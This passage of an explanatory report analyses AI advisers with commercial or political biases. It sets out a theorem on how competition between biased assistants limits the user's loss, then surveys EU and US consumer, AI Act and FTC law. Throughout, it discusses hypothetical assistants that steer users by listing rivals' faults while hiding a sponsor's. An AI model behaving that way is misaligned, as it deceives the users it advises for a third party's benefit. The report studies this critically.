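Here *U*ᵢ is the payoff of system *i*, the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1, and *u* is the user's payoff. No single system's payoff needs to be close to the user's. For example, a doctor might consult several AI systems, each of which gives weight to the patient's health but also favors drugs made by the company that funds it. If every drug has a sponsor, these biases can cancel out in the weighted average.

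When the condition holds, the user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with one perfectly loyal adviser, losing at most 2ε. The proof is short:

1. In equilibrium, no system would gain by switching to the conversation that is best for the user.
2. The weighted average of the systems' payoffs therefore wouldn't rise either.
3. That average tracks the user's payoff to within ε, so the switch could improve her payoff by at most 2ε.

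The proof requires that she respond the same way whichever system makes the switch. This condition holds if a loyal adviser could lead her to the best action, because she would then take that action whoever pointed it out. It also holds if she tries all the systems beforehand and then uses only the best one.

Suppose two advisers sell rival brands of headphones, and a shopper has to buy one of them. Each adviser's payoff is her satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of 0.3 if she picks its brand. The average of their payoffs is then her satisfaction plus a constant 0.15, so the condition holds with ε equal to zero, and competition gives her the better pair. If both advisers instead get the bonus for the same brand, the best choice of constant leaves ε at 0.15, and the theorem guarantees only that she loses no more than 0.3.

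Now suppose she can also choose to buy nothing. If the advisers sell different brands, their average payoff includes 0.15 when she buys and 0 when she doesn't. That makes ε 0.075, so she could lose up to 0.15. Competition among sellers therefore protects her choice of brand better than her choice of whether to buy at all, because no adviser gains when she keeps her money. The assistants in Tannenbaum's sample of conversations never recommended buying nothing. A comparison website that takes a commission on every sale has the same bias.

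Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of imperfect models can come close to human preferences. They gave one model 100 differently worded instructions for rating films, then compared the resulting sets of ratings with average human ratings. The best weighted mix had an error at least 70% lower than the best single set. A simple average did worse than the best single set, so averaging the answers of several chatbots isn't enough. In small simulated markets, moving from one adviser to two often helped the user significantly.

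The theorem assumes that the user knows how each system behaves, correctly interprets its output, and either consults every system or tests them all before choosing one. Few people meet these conditions when they ask one familiar chatbot about headphones. The theorem also assumes that companies reach an equilibrium that is very hard to calculate. In politics, rival parties do have opposite aims, but a voter benefits from that only if she hears from both.

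### The law in December 2026

An assistant might mention real drawbacks of rival products but none of the sponsored product's. Article 5 of the AI Act would ban this only if the technique is manipulative or deceptive and distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

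The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that it covers unintended manipulation. So a shop whose software had found a manipulative prompt by trial and error couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody chose the prompt.

The assistant would probably escape the ban anyway, because a slightly worse pair of headphones isn't significant harm, though a ruinous loan might be. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with other laws, don't count as harmful manipulation in themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) help with applying the ban, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) described the draft as non-binding.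 Another firm, Goodwin (2025), concluded that most chatbots face minimal duties under the Act.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the companies that develop the most capable models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess and limit several large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among important decision-makers. A developer might therefore have to test how persuasive its model is. But a headphone shop that pays to use the model and tells it to play down rival products hasn't signed the code, and its sales are far below the scale the code addresses.

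Consumer law fits the assistant better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading actions and omissions by any trader who targets consumers in the EU, even if they cause no significant harm. Correct information can still mislead through its overall presentation. A trader also breaks the rules by leaving out material information that the average consumer needs, or by hiding a commercial purpose, if this is likely to change what they decide to buy.

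An assistant that hid its sponsor would clearly risk breaking these rules. If it labeled the sponsorship prominently, the case would be less certain, because people don't expect an advertisement to list its own product's faults. It would depend on whether the average consumer still took the comparison for neutral advice. A regulator could collect evidence by changing which product is sponsored in test conversations and comparing the answers.

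The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the existing rules on misleading actions and omissions. It would also ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. A similar ban already exists, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices that fall under the directive. Under the proposal, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

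None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the act enters into force. It is unclear whether an assistant's choice of which faults to mention counts as part of an interface. If it doesn't, the older rules on omissions would still matter most.

The proposal also contains the EU's first rules for AI agents that make purchases for people. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, users would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds, or none. A separate duty to inform is supposed to stop the agents from becoming "double agents". Confirming purchases wouldn't protect a user from an assistant that plays down rival products, because she would willingly confirm the purchase it had steered her towards. The duty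 to inform might help if it forced the agent to reveal whose interests it serves.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects people who use AI agents well enough. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal welcomes many of the new bans but objects that the proposal still leaves too much work to users. The results on added requests support that objection, since the users who most need protection may be the least likely to ask for a table.

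In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, and an omission can be enough. In a 1984 case, the FTC said that a half-truth, a statement that misleads because it leaves out a further fact, is deceptive. It treated pure omissions, where the seller says nothing about a subject, as usually not deceptive, although they may still be unfair.

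The assistant's comparison looks more like a half-truth. It lists the faults of four products and none of the fifth's, which implies that the fifth has no comparable faults. The FTC would have a stronger case if the assistant also presented itself as impartial or hid the payment, and a weaker one if the assistant said clearly that it was selling one brand. Even when the FTC wins, it usually can't fine a company for a first breach of this general ban. It can order the company to stop, then seek penalties if the company disobeys.

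The FTC's powers over deception and EU consumer law don't cover an assistant that undersells a political candidate, because voters aren't buying anything. The EU's Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. An advertiser that uses personal data to choose its audience must also explain the main criteria it used. If these rules applied to a campaign chatbot that told tenants about rent limits and landlords about tax cuts, each group would learn that the campaign had picked its message for people like them. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, and they propose its approach as a model for rules that would. Even under such rules, a company that biased its own assistant for its own reasons would have no outside sponsor to name.
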